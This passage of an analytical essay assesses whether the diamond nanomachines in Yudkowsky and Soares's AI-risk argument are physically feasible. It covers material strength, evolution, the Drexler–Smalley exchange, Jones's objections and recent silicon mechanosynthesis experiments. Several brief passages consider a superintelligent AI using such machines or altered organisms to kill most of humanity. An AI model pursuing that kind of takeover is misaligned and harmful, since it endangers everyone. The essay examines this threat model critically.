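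A material's strength depends on how many strong bonds a break has to cut on its easiest path through the material, not just on the energy of each bond. The covalent bonds in lignin are each about as strong as those in diamond, yet engineers measure the strength of wood in megapascals and that of diamond in gigapascals, a unit a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute most of the difference to the density and regularity of diamond's bonds. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about bone, whose mineral has strong ionic bonds but whose structure is full of fault lines.

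Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell shows what strong materials might make possible. He calculated that a micron-sized pressure vessel of diamond or corundum would tolerate 100,000 atmospheres. He filled it to only 1,000, a hundredfold safety margin, and still found that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissue as an equal volume of red blood cells. A person with such cells could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the exact design might not work. The design is persuasive about how much oxygen a strong tank could hold, but less persuasive about how a complete machine would compare with a living cell, because tanks benefit unusually from strong walls and Freitas's device doesn't have to find its own materials or copy itself.

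### Why evolution might have missed stronger designs

If much stronger living machinery is possible, it is natural to ask why none evolved in more than three billion years. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution is a slow and short-sighted designer. A new gene that improves reproduction by 3 percent, which is a lot, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations among 100,000 organisms. (They also give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the formula in their notes gives about 920. The slip makes no difference to the argument.)

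Evolution is much less likely to produce changes that help only in combination. If five genes are useful only together, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination. A molecular arm is an extreme case, because it does nothing useful until it is complete. Wheels pose a similar problem, because a wheel and its bearing are useful only together. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three independent origins of freely rotating wheels in the history of life: ATP synthase, the rotating tail of bacteria, and a similar tail in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

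Evolution also can't go back and fix earlier designs. In fish, a nerve runs almost straight from the brain to the gills. In giraffes, the equivalent nerve runs down the whole length of the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up to the throat, a route of about fifteen feet. Rerouting it would take several changes at once, none of which would help alone.

On this account, weak bonds make evolution easier. A small mutation in a loosely held protein often produces one that does nearly the same job, and occasionally does it better. Fewer small changes to a tightly bonded structure are useful. Strengthening one part may also bring little benefit, since, as Yudkowsky points out, stronger bones do little for an animal whose muscles tear first.

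This is a good reply to the claim that evolution would already have found whatever works, but it doesn't show that the stronger machines would work. Evolution would also have failed to produce diamond machinery if such machinery were impossible. The small number of times that wheels have evolved is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all living things have ATP synthase, and a lineage that already has a good wheel gains little from inventing another. The bacterial motor contains more than a million atoms, so it shows that small evolutionary steps can build complex rotating machinery, even if they rarely do.

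titotal accepts that a designer without evolution's constraints could do better, almost by definition. The disagreement is about the head start. Evolution has had billions of years of trial and error across a whole planet, and titotal thinks that anyone in a hurry would do better to build on its results than to start again. Yudkowsky's scenario also begins with ribosomes and proteins, so the two differ mainly over how far and how fast a designer could move on from them.

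### Which corrections hold

In December 2023 titotal objected to Yudkowsky's repeated statements that van der Waals forces, rather than covalent bonds, hold proteins together. As worded, the statement is wrong because it leaves out the covalent bonds along the protein chain. In a flat sheet, one common folded form, titotal counted roughly 90 percent covalent bonds and 10 percent hydrogen bonds. Some proteins, including the keratin in hair and horn, also have covalent cross-links between their folds. Where weak forces hold a fold together, hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water usually matter more than van der Waals attraction.

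On folding, Yudkowsky's reply that he meant the weakest links is a good defence. By one participant's figures, a typical protein's folded and unfolded states differ in energy by 21 to 63 kilojoules per mole, at most about a fifth of the energy of one carbon bond. A protein engineer in the discussion had understood "static cling" the way Yudkowsky intended, and expected a protein-like molecule whose shape depended on covalent bonds to work over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids.

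Unfolding a protein is different from tearing a tissue, however. An organic chemist who checked titotal's article pointed out that load-bearing proteins, such as collagen and keratin, have continuous covalent strands. Many weak bonds together can also be stronger than a covalent chain, so a long enough strand of collagen or Kevlar will snap before the hydrogen bonds along its length let it pull out of the surrounding material. The chemist's point counts against both titotal's percentages and Yudkowsky's Scotch tape analogy, since neither the proportion of covalent bonds nor the weakest single bond reliably predicts how a material will behave.

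Other readers corrected the comparison between bone and diamond. Strength is the stress a material can take before it fails, while toughness is its resistance to breaking once a crack has started. Diamond is far stronger and harder than bone, but a crack can run cleanly through its regular crystal, whereas bone's irregular structure deflects cracks. One reader put the fracture toughness of bone at 2 to 4 MPa·√m, and up to 20 in places, against about 2 for ordinary natural diamond. Yudkowsky said he had not expected this and that it would affect which metaphors he considered valid. The same reader found a figure of 26.6 for a specially structured diamond, so a designer could probably avoid the brittleness while still using carbon.

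titotal also corrected Yudkowsky's suggestion that bone gets its strong bonds from heavy calcium nuclei. Larger atoms usually form weaker bonds, because the electrons they share are further from the nucleus. Crystalline silicon has the same arrangement of atoms as diamond and is weaker.

These corrections don't refute the basic claim about materials. titotal agrees that a machine made wholly of diamond-like material, if such a thing is possible, would be stronger than wood or bone and would withstand heat that makes proteins unfold. But the advantage may be much smaller than a comparison of single bonds suggests. Another physicist in the discussion guessed that an ideal carbon composite would beat bone, teeth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. This is one person's estimate, but it makes the relevant comparison, between whole materials. Soft tissue is much weaker than any of these,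 so the gap would be wider. But parasites already get through flesh without diamond, as one commenter observed, so extra hardness may add less to the danger than the lawnmower comparison implies.

Weak bonds also help an enzyme release its product and start again. The chemist noted that some small, fully covalent catalysts can do an enzyme's job, though they are generally less active, and that a little flexibility often helps. A designer who replaced all of a cell's weak bonds with strong ones would need another way to make the machinery release its products.

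## The case that such machines would fail or lose to cells

Richard Smalley, the chemist who attacked Drexler's proposal in public, did not think there was another way. He worked at Rice University and won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He also campaigned for public spending on nanotechnology, and thought that stories about runaway replicators put that funding at risk. His main objection was that the machines couldn't do the chemistry. Later critics have mostly asked whether a finished machine could survive in the open and compete with a bacterium.

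### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley named two problems in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. To control a reaction completely, a robot would have to hold every atom involved, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for all the fingers ("fat fingers"). An atom that bonded to a finger also might not come off ("sticky fingers"). He repeated the argument in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in September 2001, where he wrote that such robots would "never" arrive.

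Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) presents the four letters that the two men exchanged in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler's tools would hold a small reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. In one of his examples, the tool brings a carbon fragment to the workpiece and lets it bond there. The tool then twists a quarter-turn to break one of its bonds to the fragment, and pulls to break the other. This might be the missing release mechanism, because the arm's pull would free the fragment from the tool, much as weak bonds let an enzyme release its product. It works only if the pull breaks the bond to the tool before any bond in the workpiece.

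Drexler had also written that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley agreed, which the Foresight Institute counted as a concession, but he used the point to raise another objection. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy, and that no living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. He overstated the limit, since some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with very little water, but no known enzyme makes steel.

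In his second letter, Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes and that mechanical positioning would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but not the desired one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way might be "a very, very short list".

Some arithmetic shows what each of them had to establish. A group of *N* atoms has 3*N* − 6 internal coordinates, the distances and angles that describe its shape, so a reaction involving twelve atoms has thirty. An arm controls at most six quantities, three for position and three for orientation. Smalley concluded that an arm has far too little control. But existing bonds hold most of the thirty coordinates close to fixed values, and the arm doesn't need to control those. The outcome depends mainly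 on how much higher the energy barriers to the unwanted reactions are. If the reactions are otherwise alike, the chance of a particular wrong one is roughly

e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is the difference between the barriers. For a chemist who is content with 99 percent of the right product, a difference of about 11 kilojoules per mole is enough, which is about one hydrogen bond. At that error rate, though, a one-micron cube of diamond would contain more than a billion mistakes. To get down to one error in a trillion, so that most cubes came out perfect, the difference would have to be about 69 kilojoules per mole, or roughly a fifth of the energy of a carbon bond.

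That requirement is demanding but not absurd, and chemists would have to check it for every reaction on the list. Positioning helps a great deal because it prevents the chance encounters that happen in a flask, but it can't prevent wrong reactions between the tool and the atoms right next to it. Smalley didn't prove that the list is short, and Drexler's letters didn't show that it is long enough to build a factory. None of the people GiveWell interviewed for its 2015 review suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology is feasible.

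Drexler also wrote in the exchange that his nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He later called grey goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of his first book, and said the ideas behind them were obsolete within a few years. In the exchange, he therefore defended only the factory, not the outdoor swarm in Yudkowsky's argument.

### Jostling, drag and sticky surfaces

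Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, focused on the environment the machines would work in. Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* notes that *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, ran an article of his under a subtitle that said tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". But Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* reports that Jones himself thinks diamondoid machines are feasible in theory, though not a practical route to advanced nanotechnology.

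Drexler reasoned that cells work well despite soft materials and haphazard design, so engineers with better materials should easily surpass them. Jones summarized and disputed this reasoning in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, arguing that softness is an advantage in water at the nanoscale. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) lists his three reasons as low Reynolds numbers, constant Brownian motion and strong forces between surfaces.

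The Reynolds number compares an object's inertia with the drag of the fluid around it:

Re = *ρvL* / *μ*

Here *ρ* is the density of the fluid, *μ* its viscosity, *v* the object's speed and *L* its size. For a micron-sized machine swimming at 30 microns a second, about the speed of a bacterium, the Reynolds number is roughly 0.00003. If the motor stopped, the machine would coast less than a hundredth of the width of an atom, so nothing at this scale can glide, and a flywheel in water is useless. Bacteria still swim, so drag limits the possible designs but doesn't rule out such machines.

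Brownian motion, the random movement of small objects as molecules collide with them, would carry the same machine about its own width in a second, which is a problem for anything that needs to stay lined up. Cells use this motion to deliver supplies. A protein five nanometres wide takes about six thousandths of a second to wander one micron in plain water, so a bacterium's ingredients reach every part of it without pipes or pumps. This works badly over longer distances because the time grows with the square of the distance. The same protein takes about a minute to wander a tenth of a millimetre. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's article, one participant pointed out that animals have nerves for this reason, and that a designer could also wire the inside of a small machine. Wiring would bring only a modest gain in something a micron across, where random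 motion is already fast.

Surface forces are the most serious of Jones's three difficulties for a machine with moving parts. Two flat surfaces a distance *d* apart attract each other with a van der Waals pressure of

*P* = *A* / (6π*d*³)

where *A* depends on the materials and is around 10⁻¹⁹ joules for many solids in a vacuum. At a gap of one nanometre this comes to about 50 atmospheres, and at 0.3 nanometres to about 2,000. Water between the surfaces usually weakens the attraction several times over. *Nature's Nanotech 4* (2012) concludes that nanobots would not work if they followed conventional engineering, and that their makers should copy the wet, soft machines in cells, which have few flat surfaces to stick.

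Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have known about sticking since Feynman's lecture, and that Drexler analysed it in 1987 and again in *Nanosystems*. A shaft inside a close-fitting sleeve already touches it on every side, so the two surfaces can't slam together. The shaft can still turn freely if its energy hardly changes as it turns. Designers can arrange this by giving the shaft and the sleeve different numbers of atoms around their circumference, so that the bumps never all line up. This is a good answer for bearings, but it doesn't help when two loose parts have to separate, and a machine that assembles things has many loose parts. One sceptical reader of *Nanosystems* notes that friction in some of the best bearings measured so far, nested carbon nanotubes, seems to be orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures.

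Jones also argued that if the machines worked only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Participants in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* objected that a factory could keep a vacuum inside and make products that work outside it. They also pointed to probe microscopes, which position their tips to within an atom's width at room temperature. Both replies are fair defenses of Drexler's factory, but weaker defenses of the swarm. As one participant remarked, nanotechnology that needs cold and vacuum isn't much of a threat to human survival by itself. Another answered that it might still build things that are a threat.

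In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones complained that many opponents thought the flaws too obvious to explain, while supporters answered every criticism by saying that *Nanosystems* had dealt with it. He asked supporters to show that diamondoid surfaces would be stable, that parts would tolerate thermal noise and that friction would be manageable. He also asked for a working design for a motor, a way to bring ingredients into a clean interior, and a plausible path from present technology. When the Foresight Institute later asked him about progress since then, he said that design software had allowed some on the first three challenges until about 2008, and that he knew of none on the motor or the clean interior. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort led by supporters Freitas and Merkle, has kept its own list of unsolved problems since 2001. The list includes Jones's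 criticisms, and the group describes it as "almost certainly incomplete".

### Why enzymes bend

The way enzymes work helps explain Jones's preference for soft machines. A reaction passes through a strained, half-finished state between its ingredients and its product, and the energy needed to reach that state is the barrier. An enzyme binds that state more tightly than it binds the ingredients, which lowers the barrier. Lowering it by 34 kilojoules per mole, the energy of three or four hydrogen bonds, speeds up the reaction about a million times at room temperature.

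Then the enzyme has to let go. If it holds the product with an energy *E*, the product escapes after a typical time of about

(*h*/*kT*) × e^(*E*/*kT*)

where *h* is Planck's constant. At 25 times *kT* this is a hundredth of a second. At 40 times *kT* it is about ten hours, and for a full carbon bond, at well over 100, it is far longer than the age of the universe. An enzyme that relies on heat to release its product therefore has to use weak bonds, and not too many of them.

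Bending helps with both jobs. Many enzymes close around a molecule, bringing the right chemical groups into contact with it and shutting out stray water, then open to release it. Bending can also make one reaction drive another. When a protein splits ATP, the cell's main fuel molecule, the energy released can bend a distant part of the protein and force a reaction there that would not happen unaided.

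A critic argued in 2023 that mechanical assembly is self-defeating. A rigid arm can't detect whether a reaction has happened, the critic said, so it needs a flexible, enzyme-like tool at its tip, but that tool would shake too much for anyone to position it. This conclusion is premature, because a motorized arm can drive an energetically unfavorable reaction and pull the product off afterwards without relying on heat for either step. It could also detect a new bond from the force on its tip, as atomic force microscopes already do. Some of the diamond-building tools that chemists have simulated look nothing like enzymes. Flexibility works very well for a machine that floats in warm water and has no motor, but other machines may have alternatives.

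### The advantages taken one at a time

The same critic argued that each feature supposed to make tiny machines better than cells is impossible, useless or already present in living things. The table gives some of the shorter arguments with the best available replies.

| Proposed advantage | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Melting material and laying it down, like a 3D printer | Heat crosses 100 nm of water in under a tenth of a microsecond, so no spot stays hot | Drexler's machines form bonds one by one and melt nothing |
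| Metal parts | A lack of iron often limits the growth of algae, and tiny metal parts corrode quickly | A carbon machine needs little metal and could coat what it has |
| Electric motors | Magnetic motors work poorly at this size | Electrostatic motors work better when small, and cells already have motors driven by ions |
| Working at high temperatures | Some life grows at 100°C, but the weak bonds in enzymes could not survive 200°C | Stiff tools might survive, though a machine needs no such heat to harm people |
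| Hard shells | Shells, bones and single-celled algae already contain minerals that are easier to work than diamond | Diamond is stronger, if a machine can make it |

Several of these objections are sound but have little to do with Drexler's designs. The critic's arguments about vacuum and diamond are much more relevant. The critic says that a machine's parts would clump together without liquid inside. A vacuum would be worse, on this view, because every delivery from outside would let in some gas and the pumps would use too much energy.

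The energy claim is only partly right. Emptying a cubic micron of air takes at least a tenth of a picojoule, which a square micron in full sunlight collects in a ten-thousandth of a second. Leaks are a much bigger problem. A single hole one nanometre square would let in about three billion molecules every second, enough to refill the chamber in less than a hundredth of a second. Pumping them out fast enough to keep a good vacuum would take about a third of the sunlight falling on the machine, even with a perfect pump. So the machine has enough energy to maintain a vacuum only if its walls and airlocks are nearly perfect, without even one small gap. A machine that grows and copies itself outdoors would have to repair such gaps very reliably.

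Diamond has to be built in a vacuum because the fragments used to build it would react with water, air or any enzyme nearby. Jones had also objected that the outer layers of a very small diamond sphere rearrange into graphite. A participant in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms on its surface, survives melting at 270°C. Hydrogen keeps a finished surface stable, but the machine has to remove some of it to add more carbon, and unwanted reactions can happen at the bare spots.

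The critic also asked how a machine in a diamond shell could reproduce, since there is no easy way to take the shell apart at low temperature. The machine could build a copy from separate panels instead of dividing as a cell does, but it would have to join the panels without contaminating the interior, and nobody has published a complete design that does this.

In *Nanosystems*, mechanical computers made of sliding rods would control the machines' arms. Another sceptic argued that heat would shake the rods by about 0.7 nanometres, which is as much error as Drexler's design allows. After questions from a commenter, this sceptic conceded that the figure would be wrong if the mechanism held the rods as described, but still objected that Drexler's estimates of noise and energy loss are implausibly close to the limits set by quantum mechanics, when real devices should do far worse. Both agreed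 that the rods would work if they were made large and slow enough. The computer would therefore probably perform worse than Drexler promised, but a machine controlled by it could still be dangerous.

The 2023 critic's most interesting argument is that a machine able to survive outdoors would end up being a cell. It must make its own fuel and ingredients, which takes many different reactions. If only enzymes can carry out those reactions, the machine needs ribosomes to make the enzymes and water to keep them working. It is then already a cell, and its mechanical arms do nothing except build more arms. The conclusion follows if the premise about enzymes is true, but the critic supports that premise mostly with present-day chemistry. Some commenters proposed combining living machinery for growth with dry machinery for the few products that cells can't make. Yudkowsky's more recent versions,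 which start from algae and ribosomes, are closer to this combination than to the 1986 assembler, and the critic's argument has less force against them.

One commenter objected that the critic's overall case would collapse if one or two of its many steps were wrong. The objection has some merit, because a designer needs only one plan that works. But each machine would need a power supply, a clean interior, reliable chemistry, a way to copy itself and a way to correct errors, all in the same cubic micron, and solutions that address these needs one at a time may not fit together. Cells meet all of them with soft parts, but there is no comparable example with hard parts.

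The critic argued only that worrying about grey goo is a waste of time, and left open other ways a superintelligent AI might kill most of humanity. The critic also defined the target as machines that differ from all living things in some basic mechanism that makes them superior. Several commenters replied that altered organisms could be extremely dangerous without meeting that definition.

### How close cells are to the physical limits

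Another sceptic in the same discussion argued more broadly that cells are already about as efficient as any machine could be at turning energy into copies of their code or into carefully arranged matter. On this view, nanotechnology may be possible but has little to offer.

The best-known limit of this kind is Landauer's principle, described in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022). It sets a minimum amount of work for any logically irreversible operation, meaning one whose input can't be recovered from its output. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2, or about 0.003 attojoules at room temperature. The sceptic estimates that erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes some fifty times as much in practice. Even for computers the minimum isn't absolute, because it doesn't apply to reversible operations. The paper's molecular gates come close to the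 ideal despite thermal noise, though only in simulation.

Landauer's principle covers very little of what a cell does. Copying one letter of DNA involves a choice among four possibilities, or two bits, so the principle sets a minimum of about 0.03 picojoules for copying the 4.6 million letters of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Building the whole bacterium takes roughly ten billion molecules of ATP, which supply tens of thousands of times as much energy. Nearly all of that energy goes into materials and upkeep, and the principle doesn't limit how strong those materials are or what the organism does to its surroundings.

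The physicist Jeremy England derived a limit that does apply to replication. If a replicator copies itself at a rate *g* and falls back into its ingredients at a rate *δ*, the heat *Q* it gives off with each copy satisfies

*Q*/*kT* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*) − Δ*s*

where Δ*s* is the change in its internal entropy, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. England estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum. That is impressive, and it means that a replicator with the same growth rate, durability and internal entropy could at best cut its heat to about a sixth. It doesn't mean that nothing can grow faster or be tougher. A more durable replicator has a smaller *δ*, so its minimum is higher, and it would have to pay for its toughness in heat.

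Bright sunlight could supply enough energy for a machine to grow faster than algae. Turning carbon dioxide into a one-micron cube of diamond takes at least 0.1 microjoules, which a square micron in full sun receives in about two minutes. A machine that used only 1 percent of the light, about the share that crops store as plant matter, would need around three hours to collect that energy, much less time than ordinary algae take to double. The calculation leaves out how the machine would collect its carbon, make its parts or find light in a crowded population.

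Even if cells were as efficient as possible, a less efficient machine could be more dangerous. Cars use far more energy than horses, but people use them because they are faster. One commenter noted that newer chip manufacturing processes likewise use more energy and material per transistor, but make transistors that are worth it. Efficiency matters most to grey goo in its original form, where replicators must outcompete life for light, carbon and iron over many generations. Killing people is a much smaller task, and another commenter pointed out that an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity would not have to beat the microbes in rock beneath the sea floor.

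The efficiency argument weakens one premise of the lower-bound argument, that the machines could multiply in the open on sunlight and common elements. They would have to grow quickly while carrying armour and weapons that algae lack. If a factory made the machines, they would not need to compete, but someone would have to build the factory, supply it and keep it hidden.

### What outside reviewers concluded

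Official reviews of Drexler's proposal were brief. The National Academy of Sciences committee that called the eventual performance of such systems unpredictable in 2006 gave the subject four pages in a larger review requested by Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee found the work hard to judge because it falls between science, which seeks new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things that people can build soon. The committee also observed that many scientists expect people will eventually build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up.

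Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. But its report covered the subject in only two pages, which cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper Drexler had co-written and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. GiveWell thought those pages were mostly about the older idea of mobile assemblers and might not apply to a nanofactory, though they would still be relevant to the swarm.

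GiveWell's review was explicitly shallow and relied on interviews without checking the physics. The people GiveWell interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones, the route that Drexler and Yudkowsky both propose. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another long-standing proponent of the technology, thought runaway replicators ("grey goo") were physically possible but less urgent than other dangers. Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, considered such a catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely. These are informed opinions from a small group of people, several of whom had spent years arguing for or against the idea.

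Rintamaki is checking *Nanosystems* in more detail, chapter by chapter, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. The review has covered the first five chapters, whose subjects include scaling laws, molecular dynamics and uncertainty about the position of parts. It has not yet reached the chapters on errors and damage, energy loss and mechanosynthesis, where Drexler and his critics disagree most.

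## What laboratories have built so far

Smalley expected that a positioning arm could reliably carry out very few reactions. Experimenters have since found a few that work. In May 2026 a team at a company in Ottawa reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon surface, with eighteen atoms in the largest pattern. Nobody has yet built a moving part this way, let alone a machine that copies itself.

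### The plan to build with diamond

Freitas and Merkle wanted to build a diamond nanofactory directly, without starting from proteins as Drexler had proposed. They began work in late 2000, and by 2010 their group had 25 participants in four countries. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four abilities the group would need: forming bonds on diamond by mechanical force, assembling the resulting parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines side by side, and designing the machines in software. The factory would use electricity and a cooling system, and its raw material would be natural gas, propane or acetylene. A swarm that took its carbon from the air would have to use carbon dioxide, which is much harder to build from because its carbon is already bound to oxygen.

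The group hoped to place atoms on diamond, assemble parts and run many assembly lines in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It missed the first date by a wide margin. But the schedule assumed funding of $1 million to $5 million a year, and the group valued the time and equipment participants actually gave at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page they have since updated, lists a full research proposal that they wrote in 2008 and issued only in 2025. A programme this small could have failed even if its goal was achievable, so the missed date is weak evidence about what physics allows.

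Nearly all of the work was calculation. In 2007 the group finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, which it calculated were enough to make diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves. An earlier simulation of one tool shows how many questions such a study leaves unanswered. The tool was a small diamond-like cage, with two germanium atoms at its corners holding a pair of carbon atoms. An arm would lower the pair onto a diamond surface, let it bond there and pull the tool away.

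In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded easily to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Withdrawing the tool required overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical arm could easily do. But the pull could break the pair's bonds to either the tool or the diamond, and breaking those to the diamond took less energy. The germanium version of the tool failed to leave the pair behind in four of five simulated runs, and a silicon version failed every time. Two loaded tools would also fuse if they met face to face, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

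A later paper used a more detailed simulation and claimed that the germanium tool placed the pair every time. One physicist found it odd that the atoms would so reliably end up in the higher-energy state. A reader suggested that the first calculation might have neglected atomic vibrations, which can change the favoured state. Both points are reasonable, and only an experiment on diamond could show which simulation was right.

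### Why the diamond experiment stopped

Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist whom GiveWell later interviewed, led it. He joined as a sceptic, having written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas in 2004. He and Freitas began discussing experiments in January 2005, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration. The work started in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding for five years.

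Moriarty gave up on diamond after ten months because his team couldn't see what it was doing. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms of that diamond surface. The usual instrument, the scanning tunnelling microscope, holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap, but pure diamond is an insulator and carries almost no current. Without an image, an experimenter who lowers a tool and raises it again can't tell whether it left its carbon on the surface.

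None of the calculations about the tool had addressed this problem. A design can be sound on paper even if nobody can check its first step. A better microscope might solve the problem, so it doesn't show that building with diamond is impossible.

The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. The atoms on a clean silicon surface join up in tilted pairs, and the team found that it could flip a pair to tilt the other way by pressing on it with the microscope's tip. This made the pair a mechanical switch two atoms wide, but it didn't add any material to the surface.

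### Atoms pushed one by one, and molecules driven in bulk

Other researchers had already moved single atoms. In 1990, scientists at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they could slide the atoms into place without breaking or forming strong bonds. In 2003, a team used mechanical force alone to move single silicon atoms on a silicon surface, which required breaking covalent bonds. Both teams controlled exactly which atom moved, but they worked on one atom at a time and only arranged atoms on a surface, without building upwards from it.

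Chemists have made molecules that move without a microscope pushing them. Three of these chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule at one end of a platform, swings it across and releases it at the other. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive each step, so the arm moves only as fast as a chemist can add the next ingredient. All the arms in the flask do the same thing at once, and chemists can't control them individually. The arms also only carry the smaller molecules and don't build them into anything.

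Nanocars are single molecules with four round carbon cages for wheels. They can be steered individually, but only by using a microscope to move them. The faster ones have reached about 300 nanometres an hour, and at that speed they take more than three hours to cross a micron.

DNA is so far the most versatile material for building structures that move. Researchers can design strands that fold themselves into boxes, flasks and hinged containers, and one team used a folded DNA device against tumours in mice. In 2018 a group in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm between chosen positions within milliseconds. Such an arm is fast but far too floppy to pick out a single atom.

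Researchers can use a microscope to target a single atom, but they can make only one change at a time. Chemistry in a flask makes trillions of identical machines, but nobody can direct them individually. A nanofactory would need to combine the microscope's precision with the flask's output.

### Carbon on silicon

By 2023, attempts to build with mechanical force seemed to have nearly stopped. One physicist who reviewed the work guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if one was ever built. A reader replied that two or three private companies were still working on the problem. One company, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa, has since published results. The Canadian government and a banknote printer fund it, and Freitas and Merkle helped write its main papers.

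The company's researchers began with the tools. In August 2025 they described molecules that stand on silicon and offer a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. A team member explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that this is close to the smallest carbon building block. Four months later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) described a way to use such molecules.

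An ordinary microscope tip is a piece of sharpened metal, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. The Ottawa team reversed the usual roles of tip and sample. It scattered tall molecules on a silicon wafer and held above them a blunt silicon tip ending in a flat, clean patch of crystal tens of nanometres wide. As the tip passes over a molecule, the current between them produces a picture of the tip. The molecules also serve as tools for working on the flat patch.

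Each tool is a molecular cage like adamantane, with three legs that grip the wafer and two carbon atoms at the top under a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon very reactive. The team then sets the voltage to zero, lines up the tool with its target, brings the two surfaces together and draws them apart. If nothing has changed, the team tries again 0.05 nanometres closer. Afterwards it moves to a fresh molecule to image the result.

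In their first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues pulled single hydrogen atoms off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials. According to their calculations, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the reaction when the surfaces are further apart, but the barrier disappears as they come closer. Drexler had said positioning could do this. The experiment ran at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero, too cold for heat to carry the atom over the barrier.

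Taking atoms away is easier than adding them in the right place. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, did the harder job. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a target, and used a tool to leave a pair of carbon atoms there. They then put a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four. These are the results for a pattern of two such chains, side by side:

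| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the rates gives about a 70 percent chance that all four steps succeed. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks, but only in the cold and in a vacuum.

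On bare silicon, without the hydrogen, the same tool was much less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They could work toward a particular arrangement for only about five steps before something went wrong. They then replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. When one step left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they found and removed it.

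### How much the silicon results show

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an enthusiastic commentary in a cryonics newsletter, argues that the experiments have turned "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" into design problems. That is right for these reactions, since a molecular tool can carry carbon to a chosen place and release it, and changing one part of the tool can change what it does. But Smalley asked how many reactions would work reliably. So far there are about four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, putting carbon on silicon and putting carbon on carbon. None of them took place on diamond, so the Nanofactory Collaboration has not yet reached its first practical goal.

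Everyone who wrote the papers works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents, and no other laboratory has reported repeating the work. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as company property. The team identifies its products by comparing images with simulations, and Blue and colleagues acknowledge that the images can't show exactly what kind of bond has formed. The images, simulations and changes in the tool agree well, so the main claim is probably correct, but replication by a second laboratory would make it much more certain.

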